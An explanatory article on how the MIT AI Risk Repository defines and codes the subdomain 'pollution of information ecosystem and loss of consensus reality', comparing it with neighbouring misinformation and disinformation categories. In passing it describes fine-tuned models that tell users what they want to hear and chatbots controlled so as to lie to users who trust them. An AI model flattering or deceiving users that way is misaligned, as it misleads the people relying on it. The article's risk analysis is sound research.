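# How the MIT AI Risk Repository defines information ecosystem pollution

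## What is the MIT AI Risk Repository, and what does subdomain 3.2 say?

The MIT AI Risk Repository is a free public database that sorts risks from artificial intelligence using two taxonomies. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and partner institutions collect the risks from frameworks published by others. The database therefore shows what the literature on AI risk contains, but does not measure how likely or severe any risk is. Subdomain 3.2, "Pollution of information ecosystem and loss of consensus reality", is one of 24 categories in the more detailed taxonomy. It concerns harm to the information that a whole society shares.

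An information ecosystem is the set of sources, channels and habits through which a society produces, shares and checks information. It includes newsrooms, search engines, and people who forward articles to friends or question the ones they receive. Consensus reality is the set of basic facts that most members of a society accept, such as who won the last election. Voters usually agree on that even when they disagree about whether the government deserves to stay in office, but if they stop agreeing, the election result is no longer part of consensus reality.

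### Who made the repository, and why

The repository belongs to the MIT AI Risk Initiative. According to its *About Us* page, the initiative works closely with researchers at the University of Queensland and is based at MIT FutureTech, which studies the technical and economic foundations of progress in computing. When the repository opened in August 2024, MIT CSAIL, the university's computer science and AI laboratory, also named the Future of Life Institute, KU Leuven and the company Harmony Intelligence as collaborators. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024), the paper that describes the repository, appeared as a preprint that month. The team revised it in March 2026, and the journal *Patterns* has since published it.

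The project began in response to inconsistent terminology. *The AI risk repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) states in its abstract that researchers, policymakers and technology companies use the same word for different problems and different words for the same problem. "Privacy" is one of its examples, since two frameworks may both list it and mean different harms. Definitions of "risk" also vary. Only twelve of the documents in the repository define it explicitly. Several of these combine the probability of a harm with its severity, one multiplies hazard by exposure by vulnerability, and others refer to the effect of uncertainty on objectives. Other documents cover much the same subject matter under "harms of AI", "AI ethics" or "social impacts".

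The literature on AI risk is scattered across journals, preprints and industry reports. Peter Slattery, who led the project, told MIT CSAIL he worried that decision-makers "may unwittingly consult incomplete overviews" and "develop collective blind spots" as a result. The repository is meant to give them a common frame of reference.

### What it holds

The first version of the repository held 777 risks drawn from 43 documents, with quotations and page numbers for each risk, according to MIT Sloan, the university's business school. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Update* (2025) lists three updates, which added 13 documents in December 2024, nine in April 2025 and nine in December 2025, for a total of 74. The 2026 version of the paper counts 1,725 risks in those documents.

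Slattery and colleagues wanted broad classifications of AI risk, so they left out documents about a single sector, location or category of risk. They also left out documents that weren't in English. A specialist study of filter bubbles or online misinformation would therefore be excluded, and the entries under subdomain 3.2 come from general surveys of AI risk that mention information ecosystem pollution.

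The database has two taxonomies because some frameworks list causes of risk, others list hazards and harms, and the team found that neither kind fit into the other.

The Causal Taxonomy describes how a risk comes about. For each risk, coders record the entity whose decision or action causes it (a human or an AI system), the intent (whether the outcome is an expected or unexpected result of pursuing a goal) and the timing (before or after deployment). The team considers an AI system deployed when end users, and not only developers, are using it. Each of the three variables has an "Other" option for risks that the source leaves ambiguous or that fit both answers. If a source describes a person using a language model to write fake news for political gain, coders would classify the risk as human, intentional and post-deployment. They classify each risk as the source presents it and do not guess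 at unstated intentions.

The Domain Taxonomy sorts the same risks by the kind of hazard or harm. Its seven domains are discrimination and toxicity; privacy and security; misinformation; malicious actors and misuse; human-computer interaction; socioeconomic and environmental harms; and AI system safety, failures and limitations. These contain 24 subdomains, one more than in 2024, because the team added one for risks from AI systems interacting with each other. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that the domains overlap. A risk such as AI-generated disinformation could reasonably go under two of them, in which case the coder picks the single most relevant category.

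Misinformation, the third domain, has two subdomains. Subdomain 3.1 covers false or misleading information that AI systems spread without anyone meaning to deceive, and 3.2 covers damage to the shared stock of information. The domain contains 5 percent of all risks in the database. In the 2026 version, 3.2 accounts for about 1 percent, or roughly twenty entries, drawn from twelve of the 74 source documents (16 percent). In 2024, the share of documents was 12 percent, and the team listed the subdomain among the "relatively underexplored" ones. Given the rules for inclusion, these low figures show how seldom general frameworks cover the subject. They don't show how much research exists on it, much less how serious the harm would be.

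### The one-sentence definition

Slattery and colleagues give every subdomain a short definition meant to be clear to both experts and non-experts. The definition of 3.2 is a single sentence that describes a type of content, then its effect on individuals, then its effect on society. The version on the repository's website, in the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, differs from the paper's only in a verb form and some punctuation.

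The sentence opens with "Highly personalized AI-generated misinformation". This phrase covers only content that is false or misleading, generated by an AI system, and tailored to the person who receives it. A false story that a chatbot wrote once and a million people read in identical form would not qualify, because it isn't tailored to each reader.

According to the definition, this content creates "filter bubbles". In a filter bubble, personalised selection shows a person mainly what fits their existing beliefs. Under the repository's stronger definition, people "only see what matches their existing beliefs". Filter bubbles are usually associated with recommendation algorithms, which choose among articles and videos made by others. Here the system also writes the material, so it can produce an article that suits the reader even if nobody has published one.

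The next clause, "undermining shared reality", moves from the individual to society. A person in a bubble is badly informed, but when many people are in bubbles with different contents, they also lose a common set of facts to argue from. The clause applies only if people's views of the world diverge, so a population could share a false belief and still have a consensus reality.

The last clause names the consequences, weaker "social cohesion and political processes". It does not mention any election, parliament or public body, or specify how much weakening would count.

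The sentence is better read as describing what the harm would be if it happened, because the paper follows the Society for Risk Analysis in defining an AI risk as the possibility of an unfortunate occurrence. A reader who sees the sentence alone might take it as a finding that AI-generated misinformation is doing all this now, since it contains no "may" or "could" and the hedges are in the longer description.

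### The longer description

The paper's supplement has a paragraph on each subdomain. The paragraph on 3.2 describes a chain of causes, using different verbs for different links.

The description of subdomain 3.2 starts with AI systems that tailor content to individual preferences. These systems "risk creating" filter bubbles, in which people are "predominantly exposed" to news and opinions that they already agree with. The description therefore presents filter bubbles as a possibility.

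Slattery and colleagues are more confident when comparing AI-driven bubbles with those produced by ordinary browsing and recommendation algorithms. They consider the AI-driven ones "likely to be more pervasive and intense", for three reasons. AI systems adapt to a person in more sophisticated ways, for instance through reinforcement learning (training by reward) and analysis of the person's behaviour. They fit seamlessly into daily life. They are also more opaque, which presumably makes it harder for users to notice any filtering.

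Subdomain 3.2 also describes a possible effect on society. Overreliance on highly personalised AI sources "could lead to" a "splintering" of shared reality, in which groups have "vastly different understandings of what is true or important". This is again a possibility, and it depends on people relying too heavily on such sources. Someone who uses an AI assistant but also reads a newspaper and talks to the neighbours does not obviously do that. The words "or important" mean that two groups could accept exactly the same facts and still splinter in this sense, if one hears about crime all day and the other about housing.

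A second cause has little to do with personalisation. Tools for generating content can spread misinformation, such as clickbait, at higher rates. Slattery and colleagues think it "likely" that the spread of these tools will make the splintering worse, and they add that it could "potentially" leave consumers distrustful of information in general and of important institutions. Unlike people in a bubble, who believe too readily what the system supplies, people who have met too much falsehood may stop believing anything, including what is true.

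The remaining steps concern how people treat each other. The paragraph's claim that a shared sense of reality is "fundamental to social solidarity" is unhedged. Where social bonds weaken, individuals "may" grow more hostile to opposing views, which "can hinder" constructive dialogue on problems that a society has to deal with collectively, such as climate change and public health.

The description uses the word "likely" only twice, both times about degree. It says that AI bubbles are likely to be stronger than earlier ones, and that generated content is likely to aggravate the splintering of shared reality. It says only that this splintering "could" happen, and the hostility and failed dialogue are possibilities that depend on it. The description is therefore considerably more cautious than the one-sentence definition.

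Support for the chain is also fairly thin. The description cites four documents: Hogenhout's 2021 framework for ethical AI at the United Nations, a 2022 paper on extreme risks by Hendrycks and Mazeika, a 2023 report on generative AI from the Electronic Privacy Information Center, and *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, which Gabriel and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2024. Most of the chain depends on the last of these, which is cited for the adaptive power of AI systems, the splintering, the distrust and the stalled debate on climate and health. The description gives no measurement for any of the links, which is consistent with the repository's practice of reporting how its sources present a risk. A citation in the repository shows that someone has argued that an effect occurs, but it doesn't establish that the effect does occur.

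The longer description is also broader than the short definition. In the short definition, the harm begins with personalised misinformation generated by AI. In the longer description, it can begin with a system that only selects news and opinions that suit the user, and the material need not be false or generated by AI. Mass-produced clickbait counts too, even if it isn't tailored to anyone. The longer description adds general distrust of institutions and the failure to deal with common problems, but it refers to dialogue on collective issues where the short definition has "political processes".

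The name of the subdomain fits the longer version better. "Pollution" naturally describes a flood of cheaply produced content that makes every source less trustworthy, which the short definition leaves out. Slattery and colleagues wrote both texts late in the project. One of them drafted the long descriptions from the risks already coded, and the team used the two texts together to settle what each category means. Someone deciding whether a harm belongs under 3.2 should therefore read both, because the sentence on the website alone would exclude cases that the supplement clearly covers.

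## Which earlier taxonomies did the category come from?

Slattery and colleagues started from a published taxonomy that had no category like 3.2. They added the label in their first revision, before writing a definition for it, which helps to explain why the name and the one-sentence definition match only loosely.

### The starting taxonomy

The team built its taxonomies using best-fit framework synthesis, a review method that Carroll, Booth and Cooper demonstrated in 2011 on a health question. Reviewers choose the existing framework that best suits their purpose and sort their material into its categories. They look for themes in the material that doesn't fit, then add, rename or rearrange categories and sort again until everything relevant fits.

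Starting from an existing framework is faster than building categories from nothing, but Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that the first framework becomes a "lens" that may distort ideas from documents with quite different assumptions. The team tried to limit this with a rule that each risk be coded as its source presents it.

For the Domain Taxonomy they chose *Taxonomy of Risks posed by Language Models* (2022), by Laura Weidinger and colleagues at DeepMind. It was one of the most comprehensive candidates, and DeepMind researchers had developed it over several publications. It was also widely cited, with 668 citations by November 2025. A related DeepMind preprint from 2021, *Ethical and social risks of harm from language models*, had 1,106, more than any other document in the repository. The main drawback of the 2022 taxonomy was that it covers only language models, which generate text,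 so it leaves out algorithms that merely choose which news stories to show someone.

The 2022 taxonomy divides 20 risks among six areas. The area called "Misinformation Harms" covers two risks, the spread of false or misleading information and material harm from false or poor information, for instance in medicine or law. Both concern what happens to people who believe a model's output, rather than the information that a society holds in common.

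The text that accompanies them, which Slattery and colleagues used as a coding guide, does mention society. The DeepMind researchers warn there that misinformation at scale may "amplify distrust and undermine society's shared epistemology", meaning the common ways in which a society settles what counts as knowledge. They add that a false answer can make someone more confident in an unfounded opinion and so increase polarisation. They also describe the opposite harm, too much apparent agreement, which can arise when a model presents a majority opinion as fact and pushes minority views aside. Most of the ideas behind 3.2 were therefore already present in 2022, but as consequences of misinformation rather than as a separate risk.

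### Three rounds of revision

Alexander Saeri, one of the repository's authors, sorted 100 risks from the database into the 2022 categories and discussed the results with Slattery. This led to version 2, which had seven areas. Material harm no longer had its own category, and the second category under misinformation was now "Pollution of information ecosystem and loss of consensus reality". The current definition of 3.1 still includes the idea of material harm.

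| Stage | Risks coded by then | First misinformation category | Second misinformation category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting taxonomy (2022) | 0 | Disseminating false or misleading information | Causing material harm by disseminating false or poor information |
| Version 2 | 100 | Generating or spreading false information | Pollution of information ecosystem and loss of consensus reality |
| Version 3 | 200 | False or misleading information | Unchanged |
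| Version released in 2024 | 777 | Unchanged | Unchanged |

Slattery and colleagues do not explain this replacement, and give only general reasons for the first round of changes. When risks fitted an area but none of its subcategories, they looked for common themes and either turned the central ones into new subcategories or renamed an existing subcategory. They also amended names and descriptions to cover matching material from the 2021 and 2023 DeepMind papers. Either procedure could have produced subcategory 3.2.

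In the second round Saeri coded another 100 risks, and the team widened several labels and criteria to cover things that AI systems do besides generating text. In the third he coded the remaining 577, and the team wrote definitions for the first time. Only three of the 24 subcategory labels in version 2 appear word for word in version 3: "Governance failure", the label about AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human ones, and the label of 3.2.

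The label of 3.2 is thus two rounds older than its definition, and the label doesn't mention personalisation or filter bubbles. By the second round, the team wanted broader categories that could cover systems that only select content, but the short definition they wrote for 3.2 is limited to AI-generated misinformation.

### Pollution as contamination

The first half of the label exactly matches an entry in the 2023 DeepMind paper, *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*. Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues list "Pollution of information ecosystem" as one of three misinformation harms and define it as "contaminating publicly available information with false or inaccurate information". Their example is a digital commons such as Wikimedia, the family of free knowledge projects that includes Wikipedia, filling up with synthetic or inaccurate content. They mark this harm as anticipated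 rather than observed.

A separate entry covers the erosion of trust in public information. Its example is a court that dismisses genuine video evidence of a human rights violation because it might be synthetic. The remaining entry covers false beliefs, and its example is a panic over a fake video of a nuclear explosion.

Contamination in this sense can occur without personalisation. Every reader of an encyclopedia sees the same false statement, and it may mislead even careful people, because they use the encyclopedia to check facts. Weidinger and colleagues add that contamination could damage the legitimacy of shared knowledge as well as its quality.

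They also argue that a model's accuracy alone does not determine whether such large-scale effects occur, because much depends on a society's norms for sharing information and on whether it has institutions that check facts or provide authoritative accounts. They therefore assess these effects under "systemic impact", the broadest of their three layers of evaluation. The other two cover a model's capabilities and how people interact with it. A benchmark that counts a chatbot's factual errors belongs to the capability layer and cannot measure how many of those errors end up in Wikipedia.

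The 2023 taxonomy does mention personalisation, but under persuasion and manipulation, where the example is a personalised assistant that persuades someone to harm themselves.

Another document that the team reviewed for the first version uses language similar to the second half of the label. In *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023) warn that AI systems could "pollute the information ecosystem with motivated lies", and a little later describe a situation that would "erode consensus reality".

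The argument begins with disinformation that AI systems can tailor to individuals and send to millions of people at once. Many people already pay for chatbots that act as friends or lovers, and whoever controls such a chatbot could use it to lie to users who trust it. People who never know whom to believe might then retreat into ideological enclaves, afraid that anything from outside could be a sophisticated lie. Distrust drives people apart in this account, whereas the first cause of separation in the repository's long description is personalised selection, which doesn't require distrust.

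The passage combines personalised falsehood, the loss of a shared reality and weaker cooperation, so it resembles the short definition of 3.2 more closely than the DeepMind entry does. Yet the coders placed none of this paper's risks under 3.2 and spread them over six other subdomains, including 4.1, which covers deliberate disinformation. This is probably because Hendrycks and colleagues treat persuasive AI as a form of malicious use, and each risk in the database gets only one category. Slattery and colleagues do not name a source for the label, and shared vocabulary is not enough to show that they took it from either paper.

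### The twelve documents

Of the twelve source documents with risks under 3.2, five were among the 43 in the first version, which gives the 12 percent coverage of 2024:

- Lambert Hogenhout's *A Framework for Ethical AI at the United Nations* (2021)
- *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022), by Dan Hendrycks and Mantas Mazeika
- the 2023 DeepMind paper on sociotechnical evaluation
- *Generating Harms* (2023), from the Electronic Privacy Information Center
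- *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024), by Iason Gabriel and colleagues

The other seven arrived with later updates and brought coverage to 16 percent:

- *A Survey of the Potential Long-term Impacts of AI* (2022), by Sam Clarke and Jess Whittlestone
- Matthijs Maas's *Advanced AI Governance* (2023), a literature review
- *Capabilities and Risks from Frontier AI* (2023), from the UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology
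- the *AI Safety Governance Framework* (2024) of TC260, China's national technical committee for cybersecurity standards
- a taxonomy of AI, algorithmic and automation harms by Gavin Abercrombie and colleagues (2024)
- a taxonomy of systemic risks from general-purpose AI by Risto Uuk and colleagues (2025)
- a study of real-world generative AI incidents by Li and colleagues (2025)

The rise from 12 to 16 percent is weak evidence of growing interest in the subject, because the team learned of the later documents through recommendations rather than a new systematic search. Three of the seven (by Clarke and Whittlestone, by Maas, and by the UK department) were already public when the team ran its original search in April 2024. The taxonomy by Uuk and colleagues is not independent of the repository, because Uuk and Slattery co-wrote both.

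Neither of the earlier DeepMind papers, from 2021 and 2022, is among the twelve. The coders put the papers' misinformation risks under 3.1, which is understandable because the 2022 remark about shared epistemology is part of a description of false information, not a separate risk. But the coverage figure is therefore too low as a count of frameworks that mention the harm at all, since it may leave out those that treat the loss of common knowledge as one effect of misinformation.

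PromptRiskDB, a third-party site that republishes the repository's data, lists 22 entries under 3.2. Its breakdown of those entries by intent and timing matches the percentages in the paper. Four documents supply 14 of the entries: four each from Gabriel and colleagues and from Clarke and Whittlestone, and three each from Abercrombie and colleagues and from Li and colleagues. The other eight documents supply one each. Only eight of the 22 entries come from documents in the first version, so the team had few entries to draw on when it wrote its definition of 3.2.

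### From contamination to personalisation

The long description of 3.2 cites four of the five original documents. It omits the 2023 DeepMind paper, although that paper has an entry with the same name as the first half of the 3.2 label.

Based on its citations, the description's material on personalisation comes from two documents, one of which is about personal assistants. Slattery and colleagues cite Hogenhout for filter bubbles, and Hogenhout together with Gabriel and colleagues for the splintering of shared reality. They cite the Electronic Privacy Information Center and the 2022 paper by Hendrycks and Mazeika only for the sentence on misinformation and general distrust.

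The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2026), a post about the paper by Gabriel and colleagues, describes the assistants as artificial agents that converse in ordinary language and plan and carry out sequences of actions for a user. To do that well, an assistant needs a good deal of information about the user. In a passage reproduced by PromptRiskDB, Gabriel and colleagues warn about overreliance on "hyperpersonalised" assistants. They connect it with "epistemic fragmentation", a breakdown of shared knowledge in which people hold conflicting understandings of reality and do not engage with each other's beliefs. Their example is someone who asks an assistant that has information about their politics to find election information, guide their choices, or even vote for them.

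The repository's sentence about overreliance on "hyper-personalized AI information sources" is very close to this passage, both in its wording and in its reasoning.

This changes what the harm is. In the DeepMind entry, the problem is the quality of the information that everyone draws on, while in the long description it is mainly that people no longer draw on the same information. Either can happen without the other. If everyone in a town consults the same online encyclopedia and it has filled up with errors, the information is polluted, but the residents still agree with each other. If each resident instead receives accurate news, selected so differently that no two of them know about the same events, they have little common ground.

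The label covers both towns because it joins pollution and the loss of consensus reality with "and". The short definition excludes the first town because nobody tailored the errors to individual readers and the residents do not disagree, and it excludes the second because the news there is true.

### The short definition against the entries

The short definition requires personalised, AI-generated misinformation that drives people's views apart. Several entries under 3.2 don't meet all of those conditions.

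Clarke and Whittlestone focus mostly on algorithms that select content. In one entry that PromptRiskDB reproduces, they suggest that wider use of such algorithms could drive "epistemic insularity", in which groups stop learning from outsiders, and reduce trust in credible sources that serve more than one political camp. This would make a society worse at dealing with pandemics and climate change. In another entry on PromptRiskDB, they describe a continued trend towards filter bubbles and echo chambers, which "some argue is already happening". Both entries fit the second half of the short definition well, but a selection algorithm can produce these effects using only true articles written by people.

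A third entry by Clarke and Whittlestone, on poorer decisions as a result of lower trust in information, involves falsehood but doesn't clearly require personalisation, since the harm it describes could happen if everyone saw the same false claims. As reproduced by PromptRiskDB, its scenario is a pandemic more virulent than the last one, in which various actors spread misinformation and disinformation for their own ends. People adopt dangerous practices, and health services come under much greater strain.

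The Chinese framework is only about tailoring. PromptRiskDB's entry for it, *Cognitive risks (Risks of amplifying the effects of "information cocoons")*, describes AI services that collect data on users' needs, preferences and habits, then supply "formulaic and tailored information" that encloses users further. None of that information has to be false, so the entry is an awkward fit for the whole domain, which the MIT AI Risk Initiative's website describes as covering AI systems that generate or spread false information. The 2022 taxonomy may explain the placement, since none of its six areas was about how people come to see different things, and misinformation was probably the closest.

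The broader long description covers all of these entries. An entry from Gabriel and colleagues, whose title refers to "degraded and homogenised" information environments, is harder to place. PromptRiskDB lists it under 3.2. Part of it fits the category well, because degraded information could distort people's view of reality and of scientific consensus, and make them doubt everything they read. It then describes an internet saturated with AI-generated content, where more people rely on personalised assistants to stay informed. Gabriel and colleagues expect homogenisation in that setting, with people encountering less varied information and ideas.

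Homogenisation is close to the reverse of splintering. If millions of people get similar answers from similar assistants, they may end up with more beliefs in common, including wrong ones. This concern is similar to the 2022 warning about models that present majority opinion as fact. Neither the short definition nor the long description of 3.2 mentions homogenisation, so a coder relying only on those texts would have little reason to file a new risk of this kind there.

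## How does it differ from false information and from disinformation?

The misinformation domain of the Domain Taxonomy has two subdomains, "False or misleading information" (3.1) and information ecosystem pollution (3.2). "Disinformation, surveillance, and influence at scale" (4.1) belongs to the domain on malicious actors and misuse. The same false sentence could appear in a risk under any of the three. Subdomain 3.1 covers harm to a person who believes the sentence, while 3.2 covers harm to what a society can know in common. In 4.1, people use AI to deceive or control others, which neither 3.1 nor 3.2 requires.

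### The neighbouring definitions

Slattery and colleagues define subdomain 3.1, false or misleading information, as AI systems that "inadvertently generate or spread incorrect or deceptive information". This can give users inaccurate beliefs and undermine their autonomy, because people can't choose freely if they are wrong about their options. Those who act on a false belief may also suffer physical, emotional or material harm.

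The longer description of 3.1 traces the errors to technical causes, such as flawed training data, outdated knowledge and randomness in how a model picks its words. Another is fine-tuning, a later round of training, when it encourages a model to tell users what they want to hear. Such a model would also tend to confirm people's existing beliefs, so the same defect could lead to a risk under 3.1 or 3.2.

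One wrong answer to one person is enough for subdomain 3.1 (false or misleading information). The definition has no upper limit, so a chatbot that misled a million people separately would also fit. Subdomain 3.2 (information ecosystem pollution) requires an effect on the information that people share. The MIT AI Risk Initiative includes both harms in its one-line summary of the domain, which covers false information that can "mislead users and undermine shared understanding of reality".

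Subdomain 4.1, as Slattery and colleagues define it, covers people who use AI for mass disinformation, malicious surveillance, automated censorship or propaganda to sway politics, opinion or behaviour. It therefore covers more than falsehood, since surveillance gathers information instead of spreading it, and a censor can mislead people just by removing true statements. The longer description presents disinformation as the deliberate spread of false or misleading content, usually to cause harm, influence behaviour or gain money or power. Its example is a network of more than 10,000 AI-powered bots that distributed fake and hyperpartisan news during Britain's 2016 referendum on leaving the European Union.

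The distinction between 3.1 and 4.1 predates the repository. The 2022 DeepMind taxonomy limited misinformation to output produced "without malicious intent of the user" and put deliberate disinformation under malicious uses. The team added 3.2 later, and its short definition doesn't mention intent. Its place in the misinformation domain suggests that deliberate campaigns belong elsewhere. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) follows this interpretation. Its case study uses 3.1 and 3.2 to set its scope and covers only false information shared without intent to deceive.

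Only the aim separates information ecosystem pollution (3.2) from disinformation (4.1). Both cover personalised content, since the longer description of 4.1 includes disinformation that AI makes more personal and convincing, and both short definitions mention the effect on politics.

### Who causes the harm, and does anyone mean it?

The Causal Taxonomy can be used to check these distinctions, because coders recorded each risk's cause and intention separately from its subject. The figures below come from the supplement by Slattery and colleagues.

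| | 3.1 False information | 3.2 Information ecosystem | 4.1 Disinformation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cause: AI system | 87% | 36% | 11% |
| Cause: human | 4% | 23% | 72% |
| Cause: other or unclear | 9% | 41% | 17% |
| Intentional | 9% | 5% | 89% |
| Unintentional | 58% | 36% | 0% |
| Intent unspecified | 32% | 59% | 11% |

In 55 percent of the risks under subdomain 3.1 (false information), an AI system causes harm unintentionally, while in 68 percent of those under 4.1 (disinformation), a human causes it on purpose. Most of the risks in each category arise after deployment, so timing doesn't help to tell the categories apart.

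The Causal Taxonomy counts any expected result of pursuing a goal as intentional, so the label covers more than deliberate deception. This may be why coders marked 9 percent of the risks under 3.1 as intentional even though the definition of 3.1 includes the word "inadvertently".

Subdomain 3.2 has no typical pattern of cause and intent. Of its 22 entries, eight have an AI system as the cause, five have a human and nine have neither. Thirteen have no specified intention, eight are unintentional and one is intentional. Having only one intentional entry is consistent with the idea that deliberate deception belongs under 4.1, but the thirteen unspecified entries could be intentional or unintentional.

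With so few entries, each one changes a percentage by about 4.5 points. In the list on PromptRiskDB, five of the eight unintentional entries also come from two documents, one by Clarke and Whittlestone and one by Gabriel and colleagues.

Earlier figures show how unstable the shares are. In March 2025, *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* attributed 50 percent of the risks under 3.2 to AI systems and 36 percent to humans. Those shares fit a set of fourteen entries, with seven caused by AI, five by humans and two by neither. The documents that the team had added by the end of 2024 also account for fourteen entries. Over the same period, the AI share for the larger subdomain 3.1 fell only from 89 to 87 percent.

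If the team did not change its earlier codes, seven of the eight entries added since then have an unclear cause. According to PromptRiskDB, none of the eight has a specified intention. They come from four documents, which therefore account for most of the unclear entries.

One plausible explanation for so many unclear entries is that no single party causes the harm. For example, a newsroom wants clicks, a company adjusts its feed to keep people reading, and readers prefer stories they agree with. Together they can split an audience into groups that believe different facts, though none of them decided to. The "Other" option for cause explicitly includes harm from interaction between humans and AI.

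The other explanation is that the source texts are vague. A framework can list harms without identifying who causes each one, and several of the later documents are about harms or incidents. Slattery and colleagues note that existing taxonomies rarely theorise explicitly about how humans and AI interact. This makes vagueness the more likely explanation for many of the entries.

All nine entries with an unclear cause also have an unclear intention. They make up 41 percent of the subdomain's entries, the highest such share of any subdomain, compared with 2 percent for both 3.1 and 4.1. The next highest share, 35 percent, is for the loss of human agency and autonomy, another gradual change that many people's choices could bring about. This gives some support to the idea of a harm without a single author, but the codes alone aren't enough to confirm it, because coders use "Other" in both situations.

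The entry for Clarke and Whittlestone's pandemic scenario, in which actors spread falsehoods for their own ends, doesn't fit either explanation well. PromptRiskDB lists both its cause and its intention as "Other", perhaps because the passage combines honest error with deceit. Another coder could easily have classified the risk as human and intentional and placed it under 4.1.

### Four cases

If a chatbot tells someone with a headache to take twice the safe dose of a painkiller, the error belongs under subdomain 3.1, false or misleading information. Slattery and colleagues use a similar example, a language model that gives misleading information about medicines. The patient could be badly hurt, but anyone who checks the packet or asks a pharmacist will still find the right dose.

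The same error could then spread to dozens of reference pages written with AI. A careful patient who looked up the dose would find the wrong figure confirmed. The name of subdomain 3.2 fits this case well, as does its longer description, which covers content-generation tools that spread misinformation at higher rates. Its short definition doesn't fit, because every reader sees the same figure and nobody is in a filter bubble. Subdomain 3.1 could also apply, since AI systems have spread incorrect information without anyone intending it.

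The coders would likely choose 3.2 (information ecosystem pollution), since they placed the 2023 DeepMind entry on the contamination of public information there. A source that focuses on the patients who take the wrong dose would probably still go under 3.1 (false information).

In another case, an assistant gives each user true news stories that they will find agreeable. Subdomain 3.1 does not apply, because nobody has received false information. The case also falls outside the short definition of 3.2, which requires misinformation, but it fits the longer description, which requires only content that suits the user. The Chinese framework's entry on "information cocoons", which PromptRiskDB lists under 3.2, is a close precedent.

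If the company behind the assistant knows that agreeable news keeps people reading, the Causal Taxonomy would classify the bubble as intentional. The case still wouldn't fall under 4.1 if the company only wanted to sell advertising. If the company told the assistant to hide stories that embarrass one political party, the case would move to 4.1 as a form of automated censorship, even though some users might see the same headlines either way.

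A state-run network of fake accounts is the clearest example of 4.1. Its operators use a language model to write false posts for different groups of voters, aiming to change how they vote. The case also matches almost all of the short definition of 3.2, because the posts are personalised, false and generated by AI, and they could weaken both shared reality and political processes. The operators' aim puts it under 4.1. A source that described only the distrust that remained after the network closed would fit better under 3.2.

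### Text that is dull but true

A harder case is a company that uses AI to publish fifty thousand accurate, nearly identical guides to household chores, which fill the first pages of search results. This is pollution in the everyday sense, but it involves no falsehood, personalisation or political aim, so it doesn't meet the definition of 3.1 or 4.1, or the short definition of 3.2.

The longer description of 3.2 can be read slightly more broadly. It opens by referring to the "diverse effects" of personalisation and content generation on the information landscape, which could include a flood of dull text, but the only flood it goes on to describe is one of misinformation.

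Subdomain 6.3, "Economic and cultural devaluation of human effort", is the main alternative. Slattery and colleagues define it as AI producing things of economic or cultural value, destabilising systems that depend on human work. They add that the volume of AI-generated content could make cultural experiences more alike. They explain in the longer description that AI systems favour patterns that recur in their training data, so what they produce may be less varied than human work.

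The better category depends on the harm the guides cause. If they put writers out of work or make everything sound the same, the case belongs under 6.3. If they keep people from finding the one page that explains how to deal with a gas leak, 3.2 is closer, although it is odd to put accurate text in a domain called "Misinformation".

The coders have already put one such risk, Gabriel and colleagues' entry on degraded and homogenised information environments, under 3.2. PromptRiskDB lists its cause as human and its intent as intentional. It is the only intentional entry in the subdomain, although few people would set out to make the ideas they find online less varied. Its placement suggests that sameness in information belongs under 3.2 and sameness in culture under 6.3. The two are hard to separate, since a history of a city is both information and culture.

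One participant in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 international experts, described 3.2 as AI flooding the world with "too much, low-quality or fake information". This description is broad enough to include the household guides, because it counts low-quality text even if the text is true.

### One category for each risk

Several of these cases fit two categories. Slattery and colleagues accept such overlap, but their coders file each risk only under the most relevant subdomain. This keeps the counts simple because no risk appears twice, but it leaves some of the harm that 3.2 describes out of its count. For example, a campaign that destroys a country's agreement about who won an election is counted under 4.1 and not under 3.2. The 22 entries are therefore the risks that a coder judged to be mainly about damage to common information, and other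 entries may mention it in passing.

One criticism is that the boundaries depend on who codes the risks. Three members of the team did the coding, with a single reviewer for each risk, and nobody has tested whether people outside the team would put the same risks in the same categories. When the team chose which documents to include, two reviewers agreed on 21 of 23 records in a trial of titles and abstracts, and on every full text they both checked. But they were judging whether a document was relevant, which is easier than deciding whether a risk belongs under 3.2 or 4.1.

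Slattery and colleagues give a partial answer. The reviewers discussed risks with the rest of the team where needed, and the team calibrated its work extensively. They also coded each risk as its source presents it, which limits guesswork.

That last rule works best when the source is specific. Nine of the 22 entries under 3.2 give no clear cause or intention, so a coder has little guidance. Experts also interpret the category differently when they have only the definition. Another participant in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* discussed 3.2 in terms of China, Russia and the United States using AI-generated media to spread distrust, which is much closer to 4.1.

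Slattery and colleagues list the missing test as a limitation and call for a test with coders from outside the team. They also concede that having two people extract and code every risk would reduce bias and error.

Attempts to automate the coding have not filled the gap. *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) describes a tool that uses a language model to sort reported AI incidents into the repository's categories. The tool "still misclassifies some incidents". Spot checks found that roughly 20 percent of incidents may have a severity rating one or two points away from a human's, but there is no matching figure for the choice of subdomain.

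A later project compared five language models with six human reviewers on six documents about AI governance, then used the chosen model to classify more than 950 documents. CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape*, a post from a Georgetown University research centre that took part, does not report how often the models and reviewers agreed. It lists "Governance failure" among the most covered risks, but a note in the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Governance Map* warns against using that result because the model did not interpret the category well enough.

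Such coding differences matter more for subdomain 3.2 than for the larger subdomains next to it. A second coder who moved four entries from 3.2 to 4.1 would remove almost a fifth of 3.2 but hardly change 4.1, which has roughly a hundred entries.

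## How have others read and used the category?

Early coverage of the repository led with its size and the gaps it revealed. ITPro's *MIT just launched a new database tracking the biggest AI risks* opened with the finding that most frameworks for adopting AI safely leave out key risks. The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *MIT Researchers Create an AI Risk Repository* (2024) contrasted familiar problems, such as biased opinions and hallucinations (false statements that a model generates), with threats specific to certain programs or niche applications. Information ecosystem pollution doesn't fit either description well, because it isn't a fault in one answer or limited to a niche.

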